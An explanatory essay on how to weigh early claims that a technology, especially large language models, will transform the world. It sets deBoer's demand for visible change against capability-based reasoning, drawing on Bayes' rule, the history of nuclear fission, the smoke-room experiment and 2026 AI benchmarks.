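# How to Judge Early Claims That a Technology Will Transform the World

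## What an early claim says and what could support it

An *early claim* is a claim that a technology will transform the world, made before the technology has had effects of that size. Inventors, investors and commentators often make such claims. People have to judge them without the best evidence, which would be the transformation itself. The main current case is artificial intelligence (AI), in particular large language models. These are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own.

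Two essays about those models reach very different conclusions. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk argues that world history will split into a pre-AI and a post-AI era. He compares the present to the arrival of the first factories in the north of England, when people could already see from the spinning jenny and the steam engine what was coming. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, answers by asking readers to look around and say whether revolutionary change has happened. Mounk argues from what the models can do and deBoer from what has happened so far, so each could accept much of the other's evidence without changing his mind.

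### How large a claim

The word "transformative" causes some of the trouble. In the strict sense, a *transformative technology* changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This usage comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which explained which kind of AI concerned the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misread it. They had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death, the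 Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

Weaker uses of "transformative" are common and legitimate, but they need flagging. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) sorts transformative change into three levels. At every level the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources it has. At the lowest level, the change stays mostly within one domain, as when nuclear weapons changed warfare. At the middle level, it reaches most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Only the top level involves change extreme enough to alter long-run measures of human progress, as the industrial revolution did. The paper calls the middle level "transformative" and the top level "radically transformative", but only the top level counts as transformative in the strict sense.

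The level matters because it decides what would count as support. Take three things a person might say about language models.

The claim that the models will matter is modest. One trade that had reorganised around them and could not easily go back would be enough to establish it. In translation, for example, a careful test of the models on the work translators actually do would already provide some support.

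"They will matter as much as electricity" is a claim about breadth, so success in translation is little evidence for it. A supporter needs signs that the models are useful in most kinds of work, and eventually a rise in productivity throughout the economy, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat as a key indicator of change at this level. The claim doesn't give a date, and they note that technologies this broad often raise productivity only after much improvement and many complementary inventions. A supporter can therefore be right and still lack evidence for a long time.

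"They will remake the world within five years" is a more extreme claim, and it adds a deadline. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for the past two centuries. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a later essay by Karnofsky, summarises a report that defines "explosive" growth as more than 30% a year. After five years, an economy growing at 3% a year is about 16% larger, while one growing at 30% is about 3.7 times as large. Anyone who predicts growth of 30% needs evidence about what the technology can do, and also about how fast firms can reorganise, how fast builders can put up power stations, and how fast regulators will let them. However, the deadline means that everyone can check the prediction in five years.

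Experts give quite different odds for different degrees of transformation when asked about each separately. The statistician and writer Nate Silver devised a "Technological Richter Scale" that rates credit cards as a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity as a technology of the century (level 8) and agriculture as a technology of the millennium (level 9), with the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how a panel of AI experts answered questions using this scale in April and May 2026. On average, they gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. These add up to a 70% chance of something at least as big as electricity and a 35% chance of something at least as big as agriculture. A headline reading "experts expect AI to transform society" could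 be based on either total.

People on opposite sides can even make the same comparison. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan presents himself as a sceptic who expects AI to be like electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), who believes that a compounding revolution is under way, also uses electricity to describe what AI is becoming for knowledge work. Caplan and Lambert may disagree less than their labels suggest. Caplan calls his own summary of the dispute "vague poetry", which is why he and Karnofsky wrote down the exact terms of a bet.

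### What it can do, who uses it, what it has changed

Even people who agree on the size of a claim often misunderstand each other because they don't separate capability, diffusion and visible effects. *Capability* is what a technology can do in tests or in expert hands. *Diffusion* is its spread through firms, households and institutions, including the reorganisation this requires. A *visible effect* is a change in daily life or public statistics that observers can attribute to the technology. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the expert panel just mentioned, makes nearly the same division between forecasts of capabilities, adoption and impact.

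In machine learning, where computers learn from data, each can be present without the next. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This is a remarkable capability. A year earlier, the panel's median expert had put the chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve any of those problems by 2040 at 60%. But no household or ordinary firm has to work differently because of the proof, so it doesn't amount to diffusion, and Lambert asks what percentage of Americans will care.

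Examples of a technology spreading without a visible effect are just as easy to find. *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (Karpf, 2026) recounts how the journalist A. J. Jacobs tried to live for 48 hours without AI, expecting little difficulty. He found that he would have to avoid the electricity and water grids, food and clothing from ordinary supply chains, and his own email, since Gmail uses machine learning to filter spam. AI had spread almost everywhere, but he hadn't noticed until he looked for it.

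Karpf tells the story to warn about how words are used. Around 2011, writers called the mundane applications "machine learning" and kept "artificial intelligence" for what computers could not yet do. Since about 2022, one label has covered both, along with things that are still fiction. A statistic about "AI adoption" may well count spam filters together with systems that solve mathematical problems, but the wide use of spam filters is no evidence that firms have adopted those systems.

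The definition of a visible effect also requires that observers be able to credit the technology, so it can miss large effects. Lambert imagines a patient whose family doctor prescribes a new miracle cure that AI helped to discover. The effect on the patient is huge, but the patient has no particular reason to thank an AI company for it. An unchanged street could therefore have at least three explanations: the technology does little, it does a lot but few people use it yet, or it is already changing lives in ways that nobody on the street can trace to it.

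Analysts who do not want to wait for a technology's visible effects look for a *leading indicator*, a measurement they expect to change first. One candidate is the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the best figure was an hour and a half on April 20, 2026, and three hours and six minutes by May 8, after METR had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. These figures are clear evidence about capability. The idea that they predict visible effects is a separate hypothesis, since a measure can climb for years without the expected effects following.

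### How evidence should move a belief

Probability theory gives a compact rule for combining an initial opinion with new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4: one chance for, four against. In that form Bayes' rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

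Karnofsky gives the neutral example of a founder who says "my startup is going to be the next Google". If, to use invented figures, one startup in 1,000 becomes a giant, the prior odds are 1 to 999. The founder then shows that revenue has doubled three years running. If 60% of future giants manage this and only 2% of other startups do, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 2, or 30. Multiplying the prior odds by 30 gives posterior odds of 30 to 999, a probability of about 3%. The claim is still very probably false, even though the evidence for it was strong.

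A founder's confidence is almost no evidence that a startup will become a giant. If 95% of future giants have founders who believe in them, and so do 90% of the startups that come to little, such belief is only about 1.06 times as common among the future giants. A lack of profit in the first year is similarly uninformative, because most future giants make no profit then either. A lack of customers after ten years is much more informative. Timing matters in the same way when a technology has not yet changed the look of an ordinary street. After four and a half years, that is strong evidence against a prediction of upheaval within five years, but very little evidence against a prediction that effects will arrive over half a century.

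The prior of one in 1,000 came from a *reference class*, the set of past cases with which a person compares the new one. The class could be all startups, or only those that have already raised money from experienced investors. If one in 100 startups in the second class becomes a giant, the same likelihood ratio of 30 gives a probability of about 23%. (In practice the ratio would probably be lower, since fast growth is more common among these startups.) Bayes' rule does not determine which class to use, and much of the argument over early claims is about that choice.

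### Who has to prove what

*Burden of proof* can mean either which side must supply evidence before the other has to change its mind or conduct, or how much evidence that side must supply. Courts distinguish the two. In English and American courts, the prosecutor in a criminal trial and the claimant in a civil suit both carry the burden, but the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the claimant usually needs only to show that the case is more likely true than not.

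Debates about technology tend to confuse how much evidence a claim needs with who must supply it. When Karnofsky asks about the burden of proof for forecasts of transformative AI, he is asking how low a reasonable prior is, and so how much evidence it would take to overcome it. Someone can think a lot of evidence is needed and still deny that advocates alone must supply it, for instance because predicting that the coming decades will look like the present is also a forecast. The amount needed may also differ between believing a claim and acting on it. A homeowner buys fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down, and a government might reasonably commission a study based on evidence that would never justify rewriting its labour laws.

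This section uses two more descriptive labels. The *bystander standard* is the demand that an early claim be backed by changes that an observer with no expertise or stake can see. deBoer's request is a clear example. The *evangelism problem* is that the people who know an early technology best are often those most committed to it, so outsiders struggle to use their testimony. Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts an example from 2023, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He observed that the alarm was loudest among the developers who had designed the technology, and said that the world must take the alarm seriously. The developers knew the systems better than he did, but Fisher and Severini point out that experts were deeply divided and that knowing how present systems work settles little about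 systems that do not exist yet.

The testimony is hardest to use when it is an *inevitability claim*, a claim that a technological outcome will happen whatever people choose. Fisher and Severini trace such claims to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that the coming technological "singularity" was more certain than the processes that would produce it. They contrast him with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called a comparable outcome likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Vinge's version requires far more proof, because its defender has to rule out every way people might stop or redirect the technology.

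*Criti-hype* is criticism of a technology, or a warning about it, that takes its promoters' inflated claims for granted. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), an essay by Richard Seymour, accuses AI insiders of this when they say their products could wipe out humanity, because such warnings also promote their work to investors as supremely important. The accusation is a reason to give the warnings less weight as evidence, since an insider could make them out of fear or to sell a product, but it doesn't show that they are false.

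Most answers to how to judge early claims draw on one of four views. deBoer holds that people should not believe such a claim until an ordinary observer can see the change. Mounk's comparison with the first factories fits a rival view, that well-tested capability is itself good evidence and is available while there is still time to prepare. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that a technology's effects can be very large and still come slowly, and that "normal" does not mean mundane. Fisher and Severini come closest to the fourth view, that claims of inevitability and urgency distort public reasoning whatever the technology turns out to do.

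## The case for waiting until an ordinary observer can see the change

In his 2025 reply to Mounk, deBoer complained that writers treated the change from language models as settled when nobody could point to it. He did not rule out that the models would change the world, and he granted that they were still very early in their history. He used four historical comparisons to show what kind of change he wanted readers to look for.

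DeBoer's first example is the car. Within 25 years of becoming a mass consumer product, he writes, it had changed the American environment so much that people only had to walk outside to see the difference. Electric light passes the same test, since anyone who climbed a hill above a town at night before and after electrification would have seen an immense change. For medicine, deBoer compares maternal death rates in 1800 and 2000. For communication, he compares how slowly news of King William IV's death spread in 1837 with how quickly the world heard of Queen Victoria's death in 1901.

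The economist Robert Gordon's *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) illustrates how large these changes were. The telegraph arrived in 1844, between the two royal deaths, and undersea cables soon linked the continents. In 1870, most American homes were dark and smoky, and people had to carry in all their water. In 1885, the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles and carried a total of 35 tons of water over the year. By 1929, American cities had electric light, running water, sewers and cars. In 2025, deBoer saw no comparable change from language models.

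Holding a new product to the record of electricity is fairer when its advocates chose that comparison themselves. In *No, I Mean It*, deBoer addresses people who rank AI with electricity or the control of fire, including Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He would be content for them to drop the comparison and call language models an ordinary technology, meaning one that has consequences but doesn't change the basic daily life of most people. His demand for visible change therefore applies to claims that AI is transformative in the strict sense. A translator who says that language models have upended her trade can be right even if daily life around her hasn't changed.

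### Why an outsider might want this standard

The bystander standard appeals to people who can't judge a technology for themselves. In *The Burden of Skepticism*, Carl Sagan (1987) points out that people buying a used car kick the tyres and look under the hood, sometimes without knowing what should be there. Looking for changes in daily life is a similar check, and it requires even less technical knowledge.

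Waiting also avoids relying on people with something to sell. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, the philosopher David Hume counts a witness's interest in what he affirms as one reason to suspect his testimony. Much of the testimony about AI comes from people who work for AI companies or invest in them. Once a change is visible, as when a town is lit by electricity, an observer can confirm it without relying on such testimony.

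Large, visible changes, such as the paving of American roads, are also hard to fake. A company can rehearse a demonstration or choose a test that its product passes, and people may be doing work that the audience credits to a machine. Amazon Go shops, according to deBoer, turned out to run on cheap Indian labour, not AI.

Finally, the standard is the same for every technology, so enthusiasts can't ask for an easier test for AI than the one the car and the electric light passed, and sceptics can't make the test harder after a technology has passed it.

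### What Hume and Sagan ask for

deBoer's demand resembles a well-known rule: "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces its popularity to Sagan's 1979 book *Broca's Brain* and its origin to older arguments about miracles, above all Hume's. But the original texts support only part of the bystander standard.

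Hume argues that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". People trust testimony because they have found that it usually matches the facts. When a witness reports something very unusual, people's experience that testimony is reliable conflicts with their experience of how the world normally behaves, so the testimony becomes weaker evidence. Hume concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event.

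Bayes' rule gives a rough version of this in numbers. Someone who gives a claim a prior probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so evidence must have a likelihood ratio of 99 just to make the claim as likely as not. With a prior of one in 1,000, the ratio must be 999. A single dramatic observation could supply that much, but so could several weaker ones. Three independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 5 each multiply to 125, which is enough to overcome the 1% prior, even if none of them would impress a passer-by. (If all three came from the same company's publicity, they would not be independent, and multiplying them would be a mistake.)

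The rule sets how much evidence a claim needs, while the bystander standard also restricts what kind of evidence counts. Hume did not add that restriction. He wrote that good testimony for a miracle would require enough witnesses with good sense, education, learning and undoubted integrity. These are informed people whom others have reason to trust, not bystanders who know nothing about the subject.

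Sagan's examples also depend on specialists. His used-car buyer may bring a friend who understands engines, and he says that astronomers who pick up a strange radio signal should ask other observatories to look at the same spot before they announce anything. When people wrote to him claiming to be in contact with extraterrestrials, he asked for a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had not yet proved, and he never got one. A correct proof would have been remarkable evidence, although only mathematicians could have checked it and ordinary people would have seen no change around them.

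It is also debatable whether "AI will transform the world" is an extraordinary claim. Deming argues that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and that a claim is extraordinary only when a mass of evidence supports the exact opposite, so being new is not enough. Millions of falling stones were not evidence against the aeroplane, because stones have no engines or wings. By this definition the claim about AI is merely novel, since nobody has watched a long series of identical technologies fail.

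But this definition seems too lenient. Deming holds that past failures count only if the conditions were identical in all respects, so an inventor could dismiss every failed perpetual motion machine by changing one gear in his own. Hume gives a better example, an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly" and needed very strong testimony, because nothing in his experience resembled water turning solid. But he adds in a footnote that people in a hot country have never seen water in a Russian winter, so they can't be sure what happens to it there. The prince was entitled to doubt the reports but not to be certain they were false, and enough good witnesses should have changed his mind even if there was never a frost at home. deBoer's scepticism mostly stays within the same limits, and he writes that he could be wrong.

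### The missing deadline

DeBoer specifies no period of time in his general demand, but in his car example he allows a quarter-century from when the car became a mass consumer product. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the same allowance would give language models until late 2047.

The early history of the car shows why this matters. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States* gives 194,400 registered cars for that year. Four years later, when the Model T was about as old as ChatGPT is now, there were 902,600, or roughly one for every hundred Americans. By 1929 there were 23.1 million, about one for every five. A bystander in 1912 would have seen some cars, but the highways, suburbs and supermarkets that Gordon credits to this wave of inventions were mostly still to come. A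 report from that bystander that no revolution had happened would have been accurate but a poor guide to the next 20 years.

Without a deadline, neither side has to admit it was wrong. People who predict a revolution can always say "Wait until next year!", as deBoer complains, but a sceptic can also say every year that it hasn't happened yet.

A defender might reply that 25 years is too long to allow for software. Cars needed factories, fuel stations and paved roads, while anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. This is a fair reason to expect faster adoption, but a weaker reason to expect visible effects sooner, because firms and schools still have to reorganise their work around the new tool.

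A better reply is to take the deadline from the claim itself. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom deBoer criticises for his expectations of AI, gives dates in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

These figures determine how much a year without AGI should count against Alexander's forecast. If 2034 ends without AGI, he has to discard the 50 percentage points he had placed on the years through 2034. Of the 50 points that remain, 25 fall between 2035 and 2045, so his chance of AGI by the end of 2045 should drop from 75% to 50%. If only 2027 had passed, 75 points would remain, 50 of them before the end of 2045, and the chance would drop only to 67%. This calculation assumes that he learns nothing from those years except that AGI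 did not arrive. It also concerns capability, so an observer would have to allow more time for the effects to become visible.

deBoer has since named a date of his own, in an offer to bet that the economy will stay basically normal through February 2029. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gave him about a 60% chance of winning, but thought that many or all of his benchmarks would fall within six or eight years. If they both turn out to be right about 2029, they could look at the same unchanged economy and still disagree about AI.

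### The cost of finding out late

Even with a deadline, the bystander standard confirms a revolution only after it has begun to change people's lives. This suits a historian but is less helpful to a student who must choose a profession this year, or to a government whose retraining programme would take a decade to set up.

The changes that impress deBoer happened partly because some people acted before they could see the results. Gordon reports that the number of municipal waterworks supplying American homes grew tenfold between 1870 and 1900. Cities had to pay for pipes before their own residents could see the benefits, and the first towns to install electric light had no example from another town to follow.

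Later towns did, though, and this gives the defender a good answer. The hill in deBoer's example overlooks one town, but the standard can require visible change somewhere rather than everywhere. A councillor in 1895 could have taken a train to see electric light in another town, decades before most farms had any. This version of the standard gives a much earlier warning, but it also requires a judgement about whether what happened in one place will happen in others, which a bystander has no special ability to make.

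A defender of waiting can also say that the standard applies only to belief, and that people may prepare for things they don't yet believe. Sagan defends this kind of patience by saying that nobody has to decide before the evidence is in. But a person who must act still needs some estimate of the odds, and can't get one just from knowing that nobody can see the change yet.

The case for waiting depends on how much harm a late response would do. Sagan suggests that perhaps one new idea in a hundred turns out to be valid. If an early claim had only that chance of being true, preparing for it would be worthwhile only if being caught unprepared did more than 100 times as much harm as preparing. For most people who read a magazine essay about AI, waiting does almost no harm, and someone who rearranged their life for every announced revolution would waste a lot of effort. A government has more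 reason to act early if it faces a large loss that it could reduce at little expense by starting now.

### Changes that are hard to see

Two of deBoer's own comparisons don't quite fit his instruction to look around. Families knew about their own losses, but only someone who counted births and deaths across a large population could find the trend in maternal deaths. It would take further work to determine how much of the decline came from cleaner hospitals, antibiotics, blood transfusion and other changes over those 200 years. The speed at which news of a royal death spread is a little easier to observe, but a villager would still have to compare the date of the death with the date the news arrived.

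Hume wrote that raising a feather when the wind was slightly too weak to lift it would be as real a miracle as raising a house into the air, though people would be less likely to notice. Real technological changes can likewise be hard to see, which weakens deBoer's remark that a film shot in 2015 looks much like one shot in 2025. A film can show that a character has a phone without showing how much of her work, friendships or medical care now depends on it.

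The simplest fix is to let the bystander use public statistics as well as their own eyes. This makes the standard less simple, because readers have to trust whoever compiles the figures, but it allows the standard to count the maternal deaths. But statistics can't replace looking around. Gordon finds that American output per person grew slowly between 1906 and 1928, when electricity, cars, paved roads and plumbing were having their greatest initial impact on cities. He calls this a puzzle and suspects a measurement problem. Someone walking through Chicago in those years might have noticed a transformation that barely appeared in the growth figures.

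deBoer offers another way to find hidden importance, which is to take the technology away. In his follow-up, he challenges enthusiasts to spend one month without language models and another without indoor plumbing, and then to report which was harder. The rules also forbid them to use the plumbing in restaurants and gyms. Gordon had already put a similar choice to his audiences, as the Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* describes. They could keep everything invented before 2002, including running water and a Windows 98 laptop, or keep everything invented since, including the iPhone and Facebook, and give up running water and indoor toilets.

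Not everyone finds the answer obvious. Kevin Kelly, replying to Gordon on his blog The Technium, described farmers in Yunnan, in southern China, who all had mobile phones, charged by solar panels, but no running water, grid electricity or toilets at home. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a phone costs far less than a water system and the farmers may never have had the choice. A reader of deBoer's challenge who grew up in rural China with a hand pump and a brick privy would rather lose plumbing than the ideas and knowledge that the information age made possible.

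A more basic limitation of the challenge is that it compares a four-year-old technology with one that people have built their homes and cities around for more than a century. In 1880 most American families had never had indoor plumbing, so they could have managed a month without it. deBoer's test is therefore a good answer to anyone who says that language models *already* matter more than plumbing, but it is little evidence of whether they will matter that much in 2050.

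### The standard and deBoer's opinions about language models

deBoer's 2025 essay also makes several claims about what language models can do, and readers can reject these without rejecting the standard. He wrote that the models do not reason, that most of their achievements were "tricks", and that their habit of inventing facts was getting worse as they became more powerful. As evidence, he mentioned that ChatGPT had lost at chess to a games console from 1978. By May 2026, however, METR's tests had found a model that usually completed software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, which is hard to dismiss as a trick.

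But the bystander standard doesn't depend on how the models work. Someone who thought the electric lamp was a conjuring trick could still have climbed the hill and seen the town lit up. A person can also wait for visible change without having a low opinion of today's AI. Karpf, writing in September 2026, accepts that AI is real and applies the word "vaporware", meaning a product that companies advertise but don't have, only to the future they promise.

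Someone can share deBoer's doubts about the models and still reject his standard. He argues that they make too many errors for urgent medical decisions. That is a claim about capability, and a careful trial in a few hospitals could show whether he is right long before anyone outside noticed a difference.

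## The case for judging by capability before the effects arrive

A careful hospital trial can give good evidence about a technology before it has changed anything outside the hospital. People who judge early claims by capability want this kind of evidence, and they think waiting for visible effects means ignoring it during the years when it would be most useful.

*Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (Karnofsky, 2021) illustrates the reasoning with a pan of water on the stove. The water looks much the same at 150° Fahrenheit as it did at 70°, so someone watching only for bubbles can't tell that it is getting closer to boiling, but someone with a thermometer who knows that water boils at 212° can. Karnofsky also gives the example of January 2020, when COVID-19 had caused few deaths but cases were growing exponentially. If 100 people have a virus and the number doubles every three days,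 about 100,000 people will have it a month later, though a visitor to the local hospital in the first week would see nothing unusual.

In both examples, the measurement is useful only because people also know the temperature at which water boils or can estimate what share of patients will need a hospital bed. Nobody knows the equivalent of the boiling point for AI. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear measure of how transformative AI is becoming, and he distrusts judging it by how impressive the systems look. Computers could beat any human at chess long before they could reliably tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, and he has often heard one AI researcher call a result huge while another called it minor. He would rather extrapolate underlying facts that change steadily, such as the size and cost of AI models, and ask what would follow if they reached a certain point.

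### Nuclear fission from 1933 to 1945

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, said in a speech that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists then had to split atoms by bombarding them with other particles, which was laborious. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suspects that Rutherford was judging the future by the difficulty of his own work.

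Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way around the problem. If a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, each could break up another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would behave this way, and in December 1938 he suggested that the Admiralty withdraw the patent.

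That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Newspapers covered the discovery in early 1939, before it had any effect the public could see. Experts disagreed about what it meant. Yudkowsky reports that three years before Enrico Fermi oversaw the first chain reaction, he was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain one. According to Szilard, their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that a 10% chance was not remote if they might die of it.

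Experiments soon narrowed the disagreement. In March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn found that splitting uranium did release extra neutrons, and a French group published similar results that spring. In August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible.

The physicists also had an excellent leading indicator in the reproduction factor *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Each round of fissions is on average *k* times the size of the last. If *k* is 0.87, the reaction shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size after 50 rounds, but if *k* is even slightly above 1, the reaction grows. In 1941, Fermi's first test pile of uranium and graphite implied a *k* of about 0.87, even for a pile of unlimited size. Purer materials and a better layout raised *k* above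 1 in 1942, and on December 2 Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

The reaction produced about half a watt, and nobody in the street outside could have noticed it. The work was already secret, and most people first learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima in August 1945. A bystander in 1944 who judged fission by its visible effects would have concluded that it had changed nothing.

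This history supports the capability view for the years after March 1939, when physicists had strong evidence six years before the public saw any result. It supports the view less for earlier years. Szilard's idea was sound, but he had no element to try it on, and a government that trusted Rutherford over him in 1935 would not have been foolish. The case is also unusually favourable to that view, because physicists knew exactly what would happen when *k* passed 1, and one government wanted one product and would pay almost anything for it.

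### The room full of smoke

Yudkowsky argues that people may fail to act on early evidence even when it is in front of them. He relies on an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). As students filled in a questionnaire, white smoke began to come through a vent and eventually filled the room. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three, and some sat with two actors told to appear unconcerned.

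Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with the actors. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of three real participants, or 38%. If each group member had decided independently and been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Eight groups are too few to give a precise rate, but the gap is much too large to be due to luck.

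Most people who stayed said they had decided the smoke was something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. They did not say they had been frightened and had stayed out of embarrassment. Two thought it was a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

Psychologists call this the bystander effect. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a guide from a group that promotes open research, gives two explanations, that people in groups expect someone else to take responsibility and that they hesitate when others do nothing. The bystander standard has a similar name, but it is a rule about what evidence a claim needs, not a finding about how the presence of others changes what people do.

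The experiment does bear on the standard in one way, because people who look for signs of a revolution also notice how others react. If a thousand people are calm mainly because the others are, their calm is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements.

### Whether anyone needs a fire alarm

Yudkowsky observes that smoke under a door is a better sign of fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false. People still leave the building when an alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going. He argues that no event will serve as such an alarm for AGI, because people will always be able to explain away any advance that falls short of it. For example, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned both that AI had progressed and that chess was easier for machines than many had thought.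 The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, quotes his essay's conclusion that people can either act despite this uncertainty or wait until it is too late to help much.

He also doubts that experts who call AGI distant have a model of how the field will develop. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them.

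Yudkowsky's argument is a good one against confident claims that a technology is far away, but it gives little reason to think that one is near. He cites Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away and helped achieve it two years later. But as Yudkowsky acknowledges, people also said "fifty years" when flight really was 50 years away. If experts are equally pessimistic in both situations, their pessimism is weak evidence either way. His argument also weakens the case for judging by capability, because a sign that people can always dispute is a poor guide to timing.

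The researcher Katja Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that fire alarms don't reliably work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people sitting with actors stayed in the room even after an alarm rang. When a Woolworths shop in Manchester burned in 1979, all ten people who died had been in its restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace suspects that alarms help mostly by waking people up or alerting them to a fire they haven't noticed. In schools and dormitories, people also leave because someone in authority will be angry if they stay.

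Grace also argues that societies often respond to danger without any alarm. A few scientists began to worry about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the concern grew despite opposition until researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss it. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them. People had been worried and investigating before the report appeared.

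Grace also questions whether the groups in the smoke room were the ones making a mistake. Three people who all doubt the smoke is dangerous have more information than one person, and the smoke was in fact harmless. She still thinks embarrassment probably makes people too slow to act on many risks, but she advises them to correct for it and keep weighing the evidence, rather than act simply because no alarm will ever sound.

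Grace's advice is more useful than Yudkowsky's for judging an early claim, because his point that AGI has no fire alarm would be equally true if AGI were a century away. She also points out that people build fire alarms. Researchers could build one for AI by choosing measurements in advance and asking institutions to agree on what they will do when the results reach a certain level.

### Three indicators for AI in late 2026

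The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, made up of small games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with humans. People could solve every game, while the most advanced AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

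By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The method matters too. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) tested a program that explored the games systematically without any training. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in a preview version, far more than the language models of the time. But even 70.3% is an enormous rise in eight months, and it shows that the March scores were not evidence of a lasting limit.

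A mathematical proof is either correct or not, so it depends much less on how testers arrange the test. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, became the next famous problem after Navier–Stokes to be solved with the help of AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites both problems as examples of how quickly the limits of AI are moving, but adds that the same models can still fail at tasks people find routine.

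The third indicator is cost. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today will cost about eight cents in a year and half a cent in two. On one test of PhD-level science questions, the cost per question was about 30 cents in January 2025 and fell in less than 18 months to 0.04 cents.

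The cost of a model's answers is close to what Karnofsky was looking for, since it changes fairly regularly and affects what firms can afford to do. But a firm that had no use for the answers at 30 cents may still have none at a fraction of a cent.

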